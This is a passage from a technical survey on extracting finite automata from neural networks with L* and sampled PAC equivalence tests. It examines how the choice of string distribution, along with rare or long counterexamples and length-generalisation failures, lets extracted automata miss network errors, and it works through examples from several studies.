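error under D′ ≤ cε + D′(strings with D′(w) > c·D(w)).

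Strings with more than 36 a's make up about 2.8% of D′. For all others the ratio is at most about 31, so the error under D′ is at most 3.1% + 2.8%, or about 6%.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a "universal distribution" m. Every distribution P in a very broad class, which includes all those a program can compute, has a finite constant c such that P(x) < c·m(x) for all x. However, no program can compute m itself, and the constants can be very large. The usual proof gives a c on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ for a distribution that takes a 100-bit program to describe.

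### The network's language and the intended language

The test compares the automaton with the network. Users often want to know how well the automaton matches the intended language. Write d(X, Y) for the probability that a string drawn from D belongs to exactly one of the languages X and Y. Then

d(automaton, intended) ≤ d(automaton, network) + d(network, intended).

Every string is either accepted or rejected, so if the automaton and the intended language differ on a string, the network must differ from one of them. The sampled test bounds only how often the automaton differs from the network. Estimating how often the network differs from the intended language requires strings with known correct labels.

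The distance on the left is also at least the difference between the two terms on the right. Mayr trained one network so poorly that it disagreed with its intended DFA on about 43% of test strings. Any automaton within 5% of that network under the same distribution disagrees with the intended DFA on about 38% to 48% of strings, though it may still describe the network very well.

The extracted automaton can also miss a network's rare mistakes. Suppose the network is wrong on 0.1% of D, and L* proposes the intended language, perhaps because the network answers all the short strings in the table correctly. This hypothesis has a 69% chance of passing a test of 369 strings. If it passes, the user receives an automaton that shows none of the network's mistakes, even if the purpose of extracting it was to find them. The guarantee still holds, because the automaton disagrees with the network on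 only 0.1% of D, well below ε = 1%.

Ye and colleagues measured this effect on artificial devices. They generated fifty random DFAs and permanently flipped the labels of a small random share of strings. They then ran a close relative of L* with a sampled test at ε = δ = 0.5%, for at most 250 rounds. These are the average distances of the extracted automata:

| Labels flipped | Distance from the original DFA | Distance from the noisy device |
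|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.17% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |

With 0.1% of labels flipped, extraction removed nearly all the errors and came close to restoring the original DFA. This helps someone who wants to recover a lost specification, but not someone auditing the device.

Systematic mistakes were more likely to remain in the extracted automata. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added strings to the original language according to a running count of their symbols. When the device differed from the original on 0.1% to 0.2% of D, the extracted automata differed by an average of 0.21% from the original and 0.12% from the device. Both distances are below ε, so the guarantee would have allowed either outcome.

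### What δ measures

The phrase "probably approximately correct" involves two different probabilities. ε limits the probability that one more string drawn from D exposes an error in a fixed automaton. δ limits the probability, over repetitions of the whole extraction, that the resulting automaton's error exceeds ε. Fernando and colleagues state that this second probability is over the drawn samples and any random choices the learner makes. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which uses the same test for automata that read trees, likewise gives δ for the entire series of equivalence queries.

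Once a run has ended, its automaton either has an error above ε or does not. With δ = 0.05, the proof does not imply that this particular automaton has a 95% probability of being good. For example, if the first hypothesis for a network is already exact, every run returns a correct automaton.

Mayr notes that passing the i-th test gives a confidence of at least 1 − δ/2ⁱ, which is 99.995% for the tenth test at δ = 0.05. This figure, too, measures how reliably the test rejects bad hypotheses, not the probability that the tenth hypothesis is good.

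The difference is clearest when every hypothesis that L* can reach has an error above ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 4.8% of runs stop if every error is just over 1%, and about 0.08% stop if every error is 2%. The other runs continue until the user interrupts them. The guarantee holds, but every automaton that passes the test has an error above ε.

Ye and colleagues came close to this case when they flipped 1% of labels with ε = 0.5%. They report that such devices rarely led to a hypothesis that passed the test, so most runs used all 250 rounds.

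Mayr warns that for some networks there may be no DFA that meets the PAC condition. This can happen only if the size of the DFA is limited. Without a limit, one can always choose a finite set of strings with total probability at least 1 − ε under D, and build a DFA that accepts only the strings in that set that the network accepts, so its error is at most ε. But if D is uniform over strings of 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, the set has about 10¹⁵ members, and L* would never finish building the DFA.

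The share of returned automata that are bad therefore depends on the networks as well as on δ. Suppose a user runs the extraction on 1,000 networks at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For 100 of them, L* always finds a good automaton. For the other 900, every hypothesis it reaches has an error just over 1%. The user can expect 100 good automata from the first group and about 43 bad ones from the second, so about 30% of the returned automata would be bad.

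## Choosing the distribution, and why long strings escape

The sampled test requires a distribution D over strings. D cannot give every string the same probability, which would be the most neutral choice, because there are infinitely many strings. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to infinity if positive and to zero if zero. The user therefore has to decide how likely each length is.

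For any distribution D and any ε > 0, there is a length such that all longer strings together have probability below ε. An automaton can be wrong on every one of these strings and still meet the PAC criterion. The choice of D affects only how large that length is.

### Five ways to draw a string

The most common method builds a string one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, including the first, the program stops with a fixed probability p, and otherwise adds a random symbol. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the probability of a string w = a₁a₂…aₙ as

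P(w) = P(a₁) · P(a₂) · … · P(aₙ) · (1 − p)ⁿ · p,

where P(aᵢ) is the probability of the symbol aᵢ. By default all symbols are equally likely. The length follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p − 1. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, describes exponentially falling lengths with uniformly random symbols as a common approach, and Ye and colleagues used it with p = 0.01.

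This method often draws very short strings. With p = 0.05 the mean length is 19, but 14% of draws have at most two symbols, including the 5% that are empty. L* has usually queried most of these strings while filling its table, so about 53 of the 369 draws in a first test provide almost no new information.

A second method sets a maximum length N and makes every length from 0 to N equally likely. This differs from making every string of up to N symbols equally likely, which Marzouk describes as the classical way to generate training data. With a two-symbol alphabet, the number of strings doubles with each added position, so for N = 50, more than half of all strings have exactly 50 symbols and only about one in 1,000 has 40 or fewer.

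Weiss and colleagues used a third method as a baseline for their own technique. They drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest. This gives a separate guarantee for each length: if a hypothesis has an error above 0.3% at any tested length, 1,000 strings of that length have at least a 95% chance of including a counterexample. Covering lengths 1 to 200 takes up to 200,000 strings, however, and the symbols in each string are still chosen uniformly at random. On networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, this baseline produced automata that handled only two or three levels of nesting, while those produced by Weiss and colleagues' own method handled eight.

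The training data can also supply the test strings, as in Zuurmond's experiments, which used random strings of up to 50 symbols. If a network fits its training data perfectly, these strings cannot reveal any difference between the network and its intended language. Zuurmond's extraction returned the intended DFA for two languages, although one network misclassified 1 of 100 separate test strings and the other misclassified 58 of 8,558. New strings from the same generator would avoid the overlap with the training data, but they would still have the same range of lengths.

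Marzouk objects that extraction methods often treat meaningful and meaningless strings alike. If a network classifies sentences as positive or negative, its answer on "I am happy" matters more than its answer on "Be to tree". Marzouk therefore proposes drawing samples from a reference language model, which assigns a probability to every string and could be a probabilistic automaton or another recurrent network. The test rarely samples strings that the reference model assigns low probability, which may include typing errors and inputs designed by an attacker. Long strings are rare here too. If the model ends a string with probability at least s after every prefix, the probability that a sampled string has n or more symbols is at most (1 − s)ⁿ.

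Marzouk also considers an oracle that returns the most probable string not yet used, which would allow a test without random draws. If the hypothesis and the network agree on all the strings returned so far, and these strings have a total probability of 99%, the error is certainly at most 1%. This is practical only if a few strings account for most of the probability. With random stopping at p = 0.05 and two equally likely symbols, covering even 95% of the probability takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ strings.

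All five methods draw plain sequences, whereas *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* samples trees to test networks on nested structures.

### How quickly long strings disappear

With random stopping, the program stops with probability p before adding each symbol, so a string reaches n symbols with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 200, this is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. It takes about 85,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one string that long. A first test of 369 strings has a 1.3% chance of including one.

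A maximum length has a harsher effect. Strings above the limit have probability zero, so the guarantee says nothing about them.

Some distributions fall off much more slowly. For example, the user can set the probability of a length of n or more to 20/(n + 20). To draw such a length, a program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and rounds 20/U − 20 down to a whole number. The average length is infinite, so the program has to shorten any draw that exceeds a cap. With a cap of 10,000 symbols, the average is about 124, not much more than the 99 for p = 0.01.

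| Length distribution | 200 symbols or more | 1,000 symbols or more | All strings from this length on may be wrong at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stopping, p = 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 44 |
| Random stopping, p = 0.05 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 90 |
| Random stopping, p = 0.01 | 13% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 459 |
| Every length from 0 to 50 equally likely | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Slow decline, 20/(n + 20) | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1,981 |

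The choice of distribution can determine whether a test accepts a useless hypothesis. For the earlier language of strings whose number of b's leaves remainder 29 when divided by 30, the one-state automaton that rejects everything has an error of 0.05% with p = 0.1, 0.55% with p = 0.05 and 2.5% with p = 0.01. At ε = 1%, this automaton meets the PAC criterion under the first two distributions but not the third.

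Zuurmond describes a similar case, in which strings have a special property if their length leaves remainder 19 when divided by 20. If the test rarely or never draws such strings, L* cannot learn the property. With p = 0.05, these strings make up 2.9% of draws, so a test of 369 strings would contain about 11 of them. With p = 0.2, they make up 0.29%, and the same test has a one in three chance of containing none. A test with a maximum length of 18 never contains any.

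Long test strings also have drawbacks. A recurrent network takes one step per symbol, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes about 50 times as long to run as one of 20. The counterexamples become longer too. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked networks against a specification, purely random testing found violations with an average length of 111 symbols, compared with 11 for a method that combined L* with an exact comparison of automata. They point out that long random counterexamples give much less insight into what is wrong with a network.

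Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton grow very large without generalizing well, so their method always returns the shortest counterexample available. Part of the problem is that a suffix of a long counterexample can become a new column in the table. A test can limit this by checking its random strings from shortest to longest, so that L* receives the shortest counterexample in the sample. The guarantee still holds if the program draws the whole sample before checking any strings.

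### Testing on shorter strings than the network will read

Suppose a user tests with p = 0.1, for an average length of 9, but the network will later read strings with p = 0.05, for an average of 19. The two distributions look similar, yet the transfer rule from the previous section gives no finite bound. A string of n symbols is

(0.05 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.9ⁿ) = 0.5 × (0.95/0.9)ⁿ

times as likely in use as in the test, and this ratio grows without limit. At 20 symbols it is about 1.5, at 50 about 7.5, and at 200 about 25,000.

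Treating long strings separately gives a usable bound. Up to length 50 the ratio is at most about 7.5, and longer strings make up 7.3% of the strings in use. Hence

error in use ≤ 7.5ε + 0.073.

For ε = 1% this bound is 14.8%, and no other cut-off improves it noticeably. For smaller ε, a later cut-off is better. The bound is 4.8% with ε = 0.1% and a cut-off at 71 symbols, and 1.6% with ε = 0.01% and a cut-off at 93. Testing directly with p = 0.05 at ε = 1% gives a better guarantee than any of these, and takes about a hundredth as many strings as the test at ε = 0.01%.

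Errors can grow in this way. An automaton that matches the network on strings of up to 50 symbols and is wrong on all longer ones has an error of 0.46% in the test, well within the tolerated 1%, but 7.3% in use.

Testing on strings that are too long is much safer than testing on strings that are too short. If the user tests with p = 0.05 and the network later reads strings with p = 0.1, the ratio is 2 × (0.9/0.95)ⁿ, which is never more than 2, so the error in use is at most 2ε. In general, testing with a smaller stopping probability than the one in use multiplies the bound by at most the ratio of the two probabilities.

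Without a cap, the slowly declining distribution has a finite constant for every stopping probability. If the error in the test is ε, the error in use is at most about 1.5ε for p = 0.05, 3.3ε for p = 0.01 and 28ε for p = 0.001. A user who does not know how long the strings will be can divide ε by the largest constant that might apply. These calculations all assume that the symbols have the same probabilities in the test as in use.

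### Why networks change on long strings

Each step of a DFA depends only on the current state and symbol, so the DFA applies the same rule at every position in a string. A trained network, however, often follows one rule on strings of the lengths it was trained on and another on longer strings. Missing long strings in the sample therefore matters more than it would if the network behaved like a DFA.

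Limited precision is one reason a network can behave differently on long strings than on short ones. A network may count symbols by adding 1 to a number in its state, which works only while the number format can represent the next integer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In single precision, the count stops increasing at 16,777,216. An automaton that matches such a network up to the limit may be wrong beyond it.

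Trained networks often stop counting correctly well before they reach a hard limit of this kind. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) compared several recurrent designs on strings of up to 2,048 symbols. One of them, a version of Gated DeltaNet, solved the easiest counting task at moderate lengths but reached only 26.8% accuracy on a majority-counting task at 2,048 symbols. The best counter, a variant of xLSTM, reached 76.3% on the same task at that length.

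The same comparison included parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which a two-state DFA can decide. A modified Gated DeltaNet scored 100% on strings of 128 symbols but 47.2% at 2,048, no better than guessing. A variant of xLSTM with an additional recurrent component scored 100% at every tested length.

Suppose a network like the modified Gated DeltaNet computes parity correctly on strings of up to 128 symbols, but on only half of all longer strings. L* would quickly propose the two-state parity automaton. With p = 0.05, strings of more than 128 symbols make up 0.13% of D, and the automaton disagrees with the network on half of them, so its error is 0.07%. It would pass a first test of 369 strings with probability about 78%.

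**Drifting states.** Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, explain why many recent recurrent designs lose track. State space models and related networks update their state by an affine rule: for a given symbol, they multiply the state vector by a matrix and add another vector. Consider an input that should leave every automaton state unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task. Let c₁ and c₂ be the vectors that represent the two states, and let A be the matrix for the whole input. If the network maps both vectors exactly to themselves, then

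A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂.

An error in the direction from one state to the other therefore stays the same size after each update, and new errors add to it. If the errors have a steady average direction, their total grows in proportion to the string's length until the classifier can no longer distinguish the states. Networks with a nonlinear update can avoid this by pulling nearby vectors back towards the correct one, but training is not guaranteed to produce such a network.

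Chung and colleagues trained 13 network designs on strings of up to 60 symbols and recorded the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which each was at least 90% accurate. Both nonlinear designs reached 1,000 on all three tasks. On counting modulo six, which takes a six-state DFA, none of the 11 affine designs got beyond 400, and several failed at 100 or earlier. Some affine designs did reach 1,000 on parity, so the theorem does not predict the length at which a particular network fails.

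The name of the architecture doesn't show how long a string a particular network can handle, either. Chung and colleagues, who reported the best result from a search over settings and random seeds, found that Gated DeltaNet was among the designs that reached length 1,000 on parity. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026), it averaged 53.4% on parity over three seeds at lengths of 41 to 500, after training on strings of up to 40. Someone who extracts an automaton has one particular network, which may be far from the best of its kind.

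Pert and colleagues trained several architectures on short strings from 21 tasks that a finite automaton can solve, then tested them on longer strings. The LSTM, an older nonlinear recurrent network, averaged 100% on 15 of the tasks, but 82.1% on brackets nested up to 12 deep and 60.3% on tracking movements around a cycle. A simple recurrent network solved the cycle task perfectly but averaged 82.2% on a task whose answer depends only on the first symbol.

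Longer training strings tended to help. Pert and colleagues suggest this is because short strings rarely contain some of the combinations a network needs to learn. With six levels of brackets, these combinations were rare in the training strings and much more common in strings of about 500 symbols.

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) attribute failures on long sequences to networks learning, from short training sequences, to process only the states that arise early in a sequence. They studied language models, not networks that accept or reject strings. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192, so the model had to process states that did not occur in training.

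About 500 additional training steps, roughly 0.1% of the original training, extended good performance from roughly 2,000 tokens to 128,000. In these steps the network started from varied states, such as the final state of another sequence, instead of always from zero. Two networks can perform about equally well at their training lengths and very differently beyond them, so a test limited to those lengths cannot distinguish them.

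For transformers, the automaton can help predict whether the network will fail on long strings. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. The results depended on whether a language belongs to C-RASP, the class of languages that can be defined in a small programming language based on counting. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in this class, but for the others it usually collapsed soon after the training length. This happened even though the paper plots only the best of up to five successful runs for each language.

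The number of states in a language's DFA is a poor guide to whether the language is in C-RASP. Parity is outside C-RASP, although its DFA has only two states. The languages (ab + bbaa)* and (ab + aabb)*, where + means "or", have very similar automata, yet transformers generalized very differently on them. Yang and colleagues removed the usual positional information from their transformers, but Pert and colleagues kept it in two of their versions, and both still scored 49.9% on parity.

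Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a regular language belongs to C-RASP. A user could apply it to the automaton extracted from a transformer. If the language is outside the class, the transformer probably disagrees with the automaton on some strings not much longer than those it was trained on, even if the two agree on every short test string. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic structure derived from the automaton, and this structure can be much larger than the automaton.

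Some networks do not break down on long strings. Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks on random languages with ten-state DFAs and checked them on strings of up to 28 symbols. The extracted automata still agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols. After extraction, a user can make the same check by drawing a separate sample at each length of interest.

### How long the shortest counterexample can be

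If two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than m + n. We can prove this by pooling the states of both machines and sorting them into at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. In each round, we then split up any states in the same group that one symbol sends to different groups. After k rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols leads one to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state.

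Once a round splits no group, no later round does either. There are m + n states, so there can be at most m + n groups and hence at most m + n − 2 rounds with a split. So if the two start states differ, some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols distinguishes them. Marzouk cites the slightly looser limit of 2k − 1 for two DFAs with k states each, and gives it as the reason researchers often set the maximum length of training strings to at least twice the number of states.

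The "remainder 29" language shows that the limit can be exact. Its DFA has 30 states and the automaton that rejects everything has one, so the limit is 29 symbols, and the shortest counterexample is a string of 29 b's. But the limit guarantees only that a counterexample exists, so it can be a poor choice of maximum length for random sampling. Only about one in 537 million random strings of 29 symbols is a counterexample, compared with about one in ten random strings of 60 symbols.

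No usefully short limit is known for trained networks in general. For the fixed-precision recurrent network with 2^3200 states, the argument above gives a limit of about 2^3200 symbols. For the unlimited-precision recurrent networks discussed earlier, no program can compute a limit from the weights and the automaton. If one could, we could decide equivalence by comparing the network and the automaton on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for these networks.

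Knowing the intended language does not help, because the network's language may differ from it and may not be regular. In the parity example, the intended DFA and the extracted automaton have two states each, so checking all strings of up to two symbols is enough to prove them identical. The network agrees with both on every string of up to 128 symbols but differs from them on a longer one.

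## Why rare strings escape

Short strings can also escape a sampled test if D gives them little probability. Let p now stand for the error of the current hypothesis under D. As in the proof of the guarantee, m independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^m. The test therefore finds at least one counterexample with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^m must be 0.05, so m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the test needs about 3/p draws.

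| Probability p of a counterexample | Chance that 369 draws include one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3.6% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 0.04% | about 3 million |

The same calculation gives the chance that a wrong hypothesis passes. The i-th test has about (1/ε) ln(2ⁱ/δ) strings, so a hypothesis with a small error p passes it with probability of about

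(δ/2ⁱ)^(p/ε).

If the hypothesis and the network disagree on a sampled string with probability p = ε, the hypothesis passes the i-th test with probability δ/2ⁱ, as in the proof. If p is a tenth of ε and δ is 0.05, it passes the first test with probability 0.025^0.1, or 69%. Lowering δ to 0.01 only reduces this to 59%, whereas keeping δ at 0.05 and dividing ε by ten reduces it to 2.5%. A user worried about rare errors should therefore lower ε rather than δ.

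### A network with a secret prefix

Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s and accepts only those that begin with a secret sequence of ten bits. Its minimal DFA has 12 states: one for each number of correct bits so far, from zero to ten, and a dead state for strings with a wrong bit among the first ten.

L* first asks about λ, 0 and 1. The network rejects all three, so L* proposes the one-state automaton that rejects everything. This hypothesis is wrong exactly on the strings that begin with the secret. If the program stops before each symbol with probability 0.05, a string reaches ten symbols with probability 0.95¹⁰, and its first ten bits are then the right ones with probability 1/1,024. Hence

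p = 0.95¹⁰ / 1,024 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁴.

A first test of 369 strings finds a string that the network accepts only about 19% of the time. In the other 81% of runs, the user receives an automaton that accepts nothing. The PAC criterion allows this because the automaton's error of 0.058% is far below ε = 1%. A 95% chance of finding an accepted string requires about 5,120 draws.

Drawing longer strings would not help much. Even if every string had at least ten symbols, only one in 1,024 would begin with the secret, because all ten symbols have to be right and each one halves the probability. A 95% chance of drawing at least one such string would still take 3,067 draws.

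Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, calls such machines combination locks and lists them and automata with dead states among the cases where random sampling tends to stop too early.

Once sampling finds a single accepted string w, L* can work out all ten bits. The network accepts w but, unless the secret happens to repeat itself, rejects w without its first symbol. That symbol must therefore lead to a new state, which stands for one correct bit. The new hypothesis has two states and still rejects everything, so w is still a counterexample and L* can reuse it without new draws. Each further pass adds a state for one more correct bit, and the ninth adds the state for nine. L* then extends this last state by one symbol, as it does with every state, so it queries the whole secret. The network accepts it, which gives L* the state for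 ten correct bits without another pass. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) credits the binary search used in each pass to Rivest and Schapire.

The automaton now has 11 states but still lacks the dead state. L* needs a continuation that begins with the full secret to distinguish the dead state from the start state, and all the continuations it has taken from w lack at least the first bit. L* therefore treats the two states as one. After a wrong bit, the automaton returns to the start state, so it accepts a wrong bit followed by the secret.

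Under D, this automaton has an error of about 0.55%, more than nine times that of "reject everything", although it is much closer to the correct DFA. The larger error makes a counterexample easier to find. A second test of 439 strings finds one with a probability of about 91%, and L* then uses it to add the dead state, which gives the exact DFA.

By the earlier bound, the whole extraction needs at most about 500 membership queries for hits of average length. For a 20-bit secret, the bound rises to about 1,600, but reaching a 95% chance of a first hit takes 8.8 million draws. Each added bit more than doubles the work before the first hit, while the work after it grows roughly with the square of the secret's length.

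### The same mistake in a trained network

Zuurmond's bachelor thesis contains a real case of the missing dead state. One of its networks learned a language over the letters a to z and the digits 1 to 5. A string belongs to the language if its digits are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in that order, with any letters scattered among them.

If all 31 symbols are equally likely, at most about six in 100,000 strings of any length belong to this language. A first test of 369 strings drawn this way would include a member only about 2% of the time. Zuurmond's generator avoided this problem by forcing a string of the rarer class whenever the ratio between the classes exceeded 1 to 50. If at least 2% of draws are members, 369 draws almost certainly include one.

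With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first run returned an automaton that went back to its start state after a digit out of order, so it accepted strings such as 212345. Only 24 of the 8,928 test strings (0.27%) showed this pattern, so the automaton was approximately correct. A second run returned an automaton that accepted exactly the intended language.

Zuurmond then repeated the extraction 200 times, and 81 runs (about 40%) failed to return the intended language. The detection formula gives a failure rate of the same order. The faulty automaton cannot be the first hypothesis, because L* cannot build it without a member of the language. If it is the second hypothesis and 0.27% of draws expose the fault, it passes the test of 439 strings with a probability of about 31%. The observed failure rate is consistent with δ = 5%, because δ limits only the probability of accepting an automaton whose error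 exceeds ε.

The network misclassified 38 of the 8,928 strings in the test set, but only five of the 200 runs picked up any of its mistakes. Zuurmond's equivalence test drew its strings from the training data, which the network fitted almost perfectly. If it had drawn strings like those in the test set, 439 draws would have included at least one mistake about 85% of the time.

Zuurmond also reports that the fault disappeared from all runs when δ was lowered from 0.05 to 0.01, but this is hard to attribute to δ. With ε = 0.01, the change adds (1/ε) ln 5, or about 161 strings, to each test. By the formula above, it multiplies the chance of a false pass by 5^(−p/ε). With p between 0.2% and 0.27%, the failure rate should fall only from about 40% to between 25% and 30%.

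Another 200 runs should therefore still have produced at least 50 faulty automata. The thesis does not give the number of runs at the new setting, but there were at least eight, since eight automata had learned a mistake of the network. Even with only eight runs, the chance of seeing no fault would be below 10%, so some other difference between the two sets of runs seems a more likely explanation. Lowering ε to 0.2%, which gives a second test of 2,192 strings, would have reduced the failure rate to about 1%.

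### Nested brackets

The best-known evidence against random sampling comes from a 2018 paper by Weiss and colleagues. They trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and the similar but simpler GRU, to recognize balanced parentheses. The 28-symbol alphabet consisted of the letters a to z and the two parentheses. Each training set had about 44,700 strings, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep, and both networks classified all their training strings correctly.

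No DFA can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth, so L* produced a series of automata that were each correct up to some depth. Each new counterexample usually extended that depth by one level. Weiss and colleagues compared random sampling for counterexamples with their own method, which groups the network's state vectors into a second automaton and looks for disagreements between it and L*'s current automaton. Both methods had the same two starting examples and 400 seconds per network.

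| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on training strings | Greatest depth handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| GRU | search through hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |
| LSTM | search through hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |

The random sampler used 1,000 strings per length. It was not a PAC test because it had no ε or δ, and the extraction ended when time ran out.

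A count of the strings explains why it did so badly. Consider strings of n symbols whose only brackets form k pairs, each inside the next, as in a(b(c)). There are C(n, 2k) ways to choose the positions of the brackets, and each of the other n − 2k positions can hold any of 26 letters. The share of such strings is therefore

C(n, 2k) · 26^(n−2k) / 28^n.

For k = 3, this share is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at six symbols, where the only such string is ((())). At 30 symbols it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, because the brackets can go in many more places. Including other strings nested at least three deep, such as ((())()), raises these shares by less than a tenth of their value at lengths up to 30.

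Adding up the shares gives the length that the sampler has to reach for an even chance of a hit:

| Depth of the counterexample | Length needed for an even chance | Found for the GRU | Found for the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 symbols, after 32.6 s | 10 symbols, after 57.5 s |
| 3 | 28 | none | 24 symbols, after 231.5 s |
| 4 | about 50 | none | none |

The sampler produced only one string of depth three, ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew, after going through about 23,000 shorter strings at roughly 100 per second. At that speed, reaching length 50 would take more than eight minutes, longer than the time limit for the entire extraction. The search through hidden states found ((())) in about two seconds for the GRU and three for the LSTM.

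These automata have a much lower error rate under a typical D than on the training strings. Suppose the program stops with probability 0.05 before each symbol, and the network classifies the resulting strings correctly. An automaton that handles two levels of nesting then has an error rate of 0.04% and passes a third test of 508 strings about 81% of the time. On the GRU's training strings, which Weiss and colleagues built to contain many nested brackets, the automaton from random sampling was wrong 12.9% of the time, about 300 times the 0.04% rate.

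The comparison is therefore a poor guide to random sampling in general. Sampling from each network's training strings would have found a counterexample to the final automaton after about eight draws on average for the GRU and about 17 for the LSTM. However, training strings could not have revealed the networks' own mistakes. The search through hidden states found one, an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

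### Email addresses and small alphabets

Random sampling did even worse on an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognize simple email addresses. The alphabet had 38 symbols, and the network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Both methods received the address 0@m.com at the start, and the sampler found no other counterexample in 400 seconds.

A valid address had to end in .com, .net, or .co. followed by two letters. A random string of any length has about a 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of ending this way, and most strings that do are still not valid addresses. At 1,000 strings per length, the sampler would need to cover more than 800 lengths, on average, to produce one valid ending.

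The search through hidden states found seven further counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. Three were invalid addresses that the network accepted, such as 25.net. But this method did not produce a useful automaton either. When time ran out, its latest hypothesis had 134 states and classified the training strings little better than guessing.

Random sampling worked well on small alphabets. In an extended version of the paper, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* (2022), Weiss and colleagues used it on networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over {0, 1}. With up to 1,000 samples per equivalence query, random sampling alone recovered all seven languages in about ten seconds each.

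The largest DFA for these languages has five states. If the hypothesis has four states, the shortest counterexample has at most seven symbols, by the limit in the previous section. Only 128 seven-bit strings exist, so 1,000 draws at that length include any particular one with a probability of 99.96%. The 28-symbol alphabet, by contrast, has 482 million strings of just six symbols.

### A later repetition with ε and δ

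Muškardin repeated the bracket experiment with a proper PAC test, at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The test drew string lengths from 4 to 20 with equal probability and chose symbols uniformly. It found its first counterexample after eight draws and its second, om(a(jvu)), after 2,163. It then accepted the next hypothesis.

The numbers fit the bracket formula. Under this distribution, about one string in 1,350 is balanced and nested at least two deep, so a wait of 2,163 draws is not surprising. Only about one in 170,000 is nested at least three deep, so the third test, with 6,685 strings, has about a 4% chance of including one. A test guided by the hypothesis then found six counterexamples to the accepted automaton, all nested three deep.

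Muškardin also ran the search through hidden states, using the original code. It too stopped after two counterexamples, far short of the eight levels reached in 2018. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Muškardin trained new networks on brackets with limited nesting. Still, the large advantage in the 2018 paper comes from two networks for a single language.

On networks trained on the Tomita grammars, the ranking was often reversed. Muškardin treated a larger extracted automaton as more accurate, since L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them. By this measure, the PAC test did better than the hidden-state search on four of the seven networks and equally well on two. For the first grammar, whose strings contain only 1s, extraction with the search produced the intended two-state DFA. Extraction with the PAC test produced a 25-state DFA because the test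 found strings that the network misclassified.

The search through hidden states also needs access to a recurrent network's internals. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* gives this as its reason for using a sampled test, which needs only the network's yes/no answers.

### Palindromes

Zuurmond also trained a network on palindromes over {a, b}, strings that read the same in both directions. As with balanced parentheses, no DFA is correct for all lengths. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, L* still stopped after 96 tests, the last of which used 6,954 strings. For the language aⁿbⁿ, in which a block of a's precedes an equally long block of b's, it stopped after 31 tests.

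The first half of a palindrome determines the second, so palindromes make up 1/2^⌊n/2⌋ of all binary strings of length n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is one in 32 at length 10, one in 1,024 at length 20 and about one in 34 million at length 50. If every length from 0 to 50 is equally likely, 7.8% of random strings are palindromes, but only 0.015% are palindromes of 18 symbols or more. An automaton that is correct up to 17 symbols and rejects everything longer therefore has about a one in three chance of passing a test of 6,954 random strings.

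Zuurmond next tried a much stricter test, with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. This test starts with a sample of 52,984 strings, and L* did not finish within the five-minute limit. The automaton it had built by then classified most short strings correctly but rejected most longer ones, including palindromes. Its accuracy fell as string length increased from about nine to 20 symbols.

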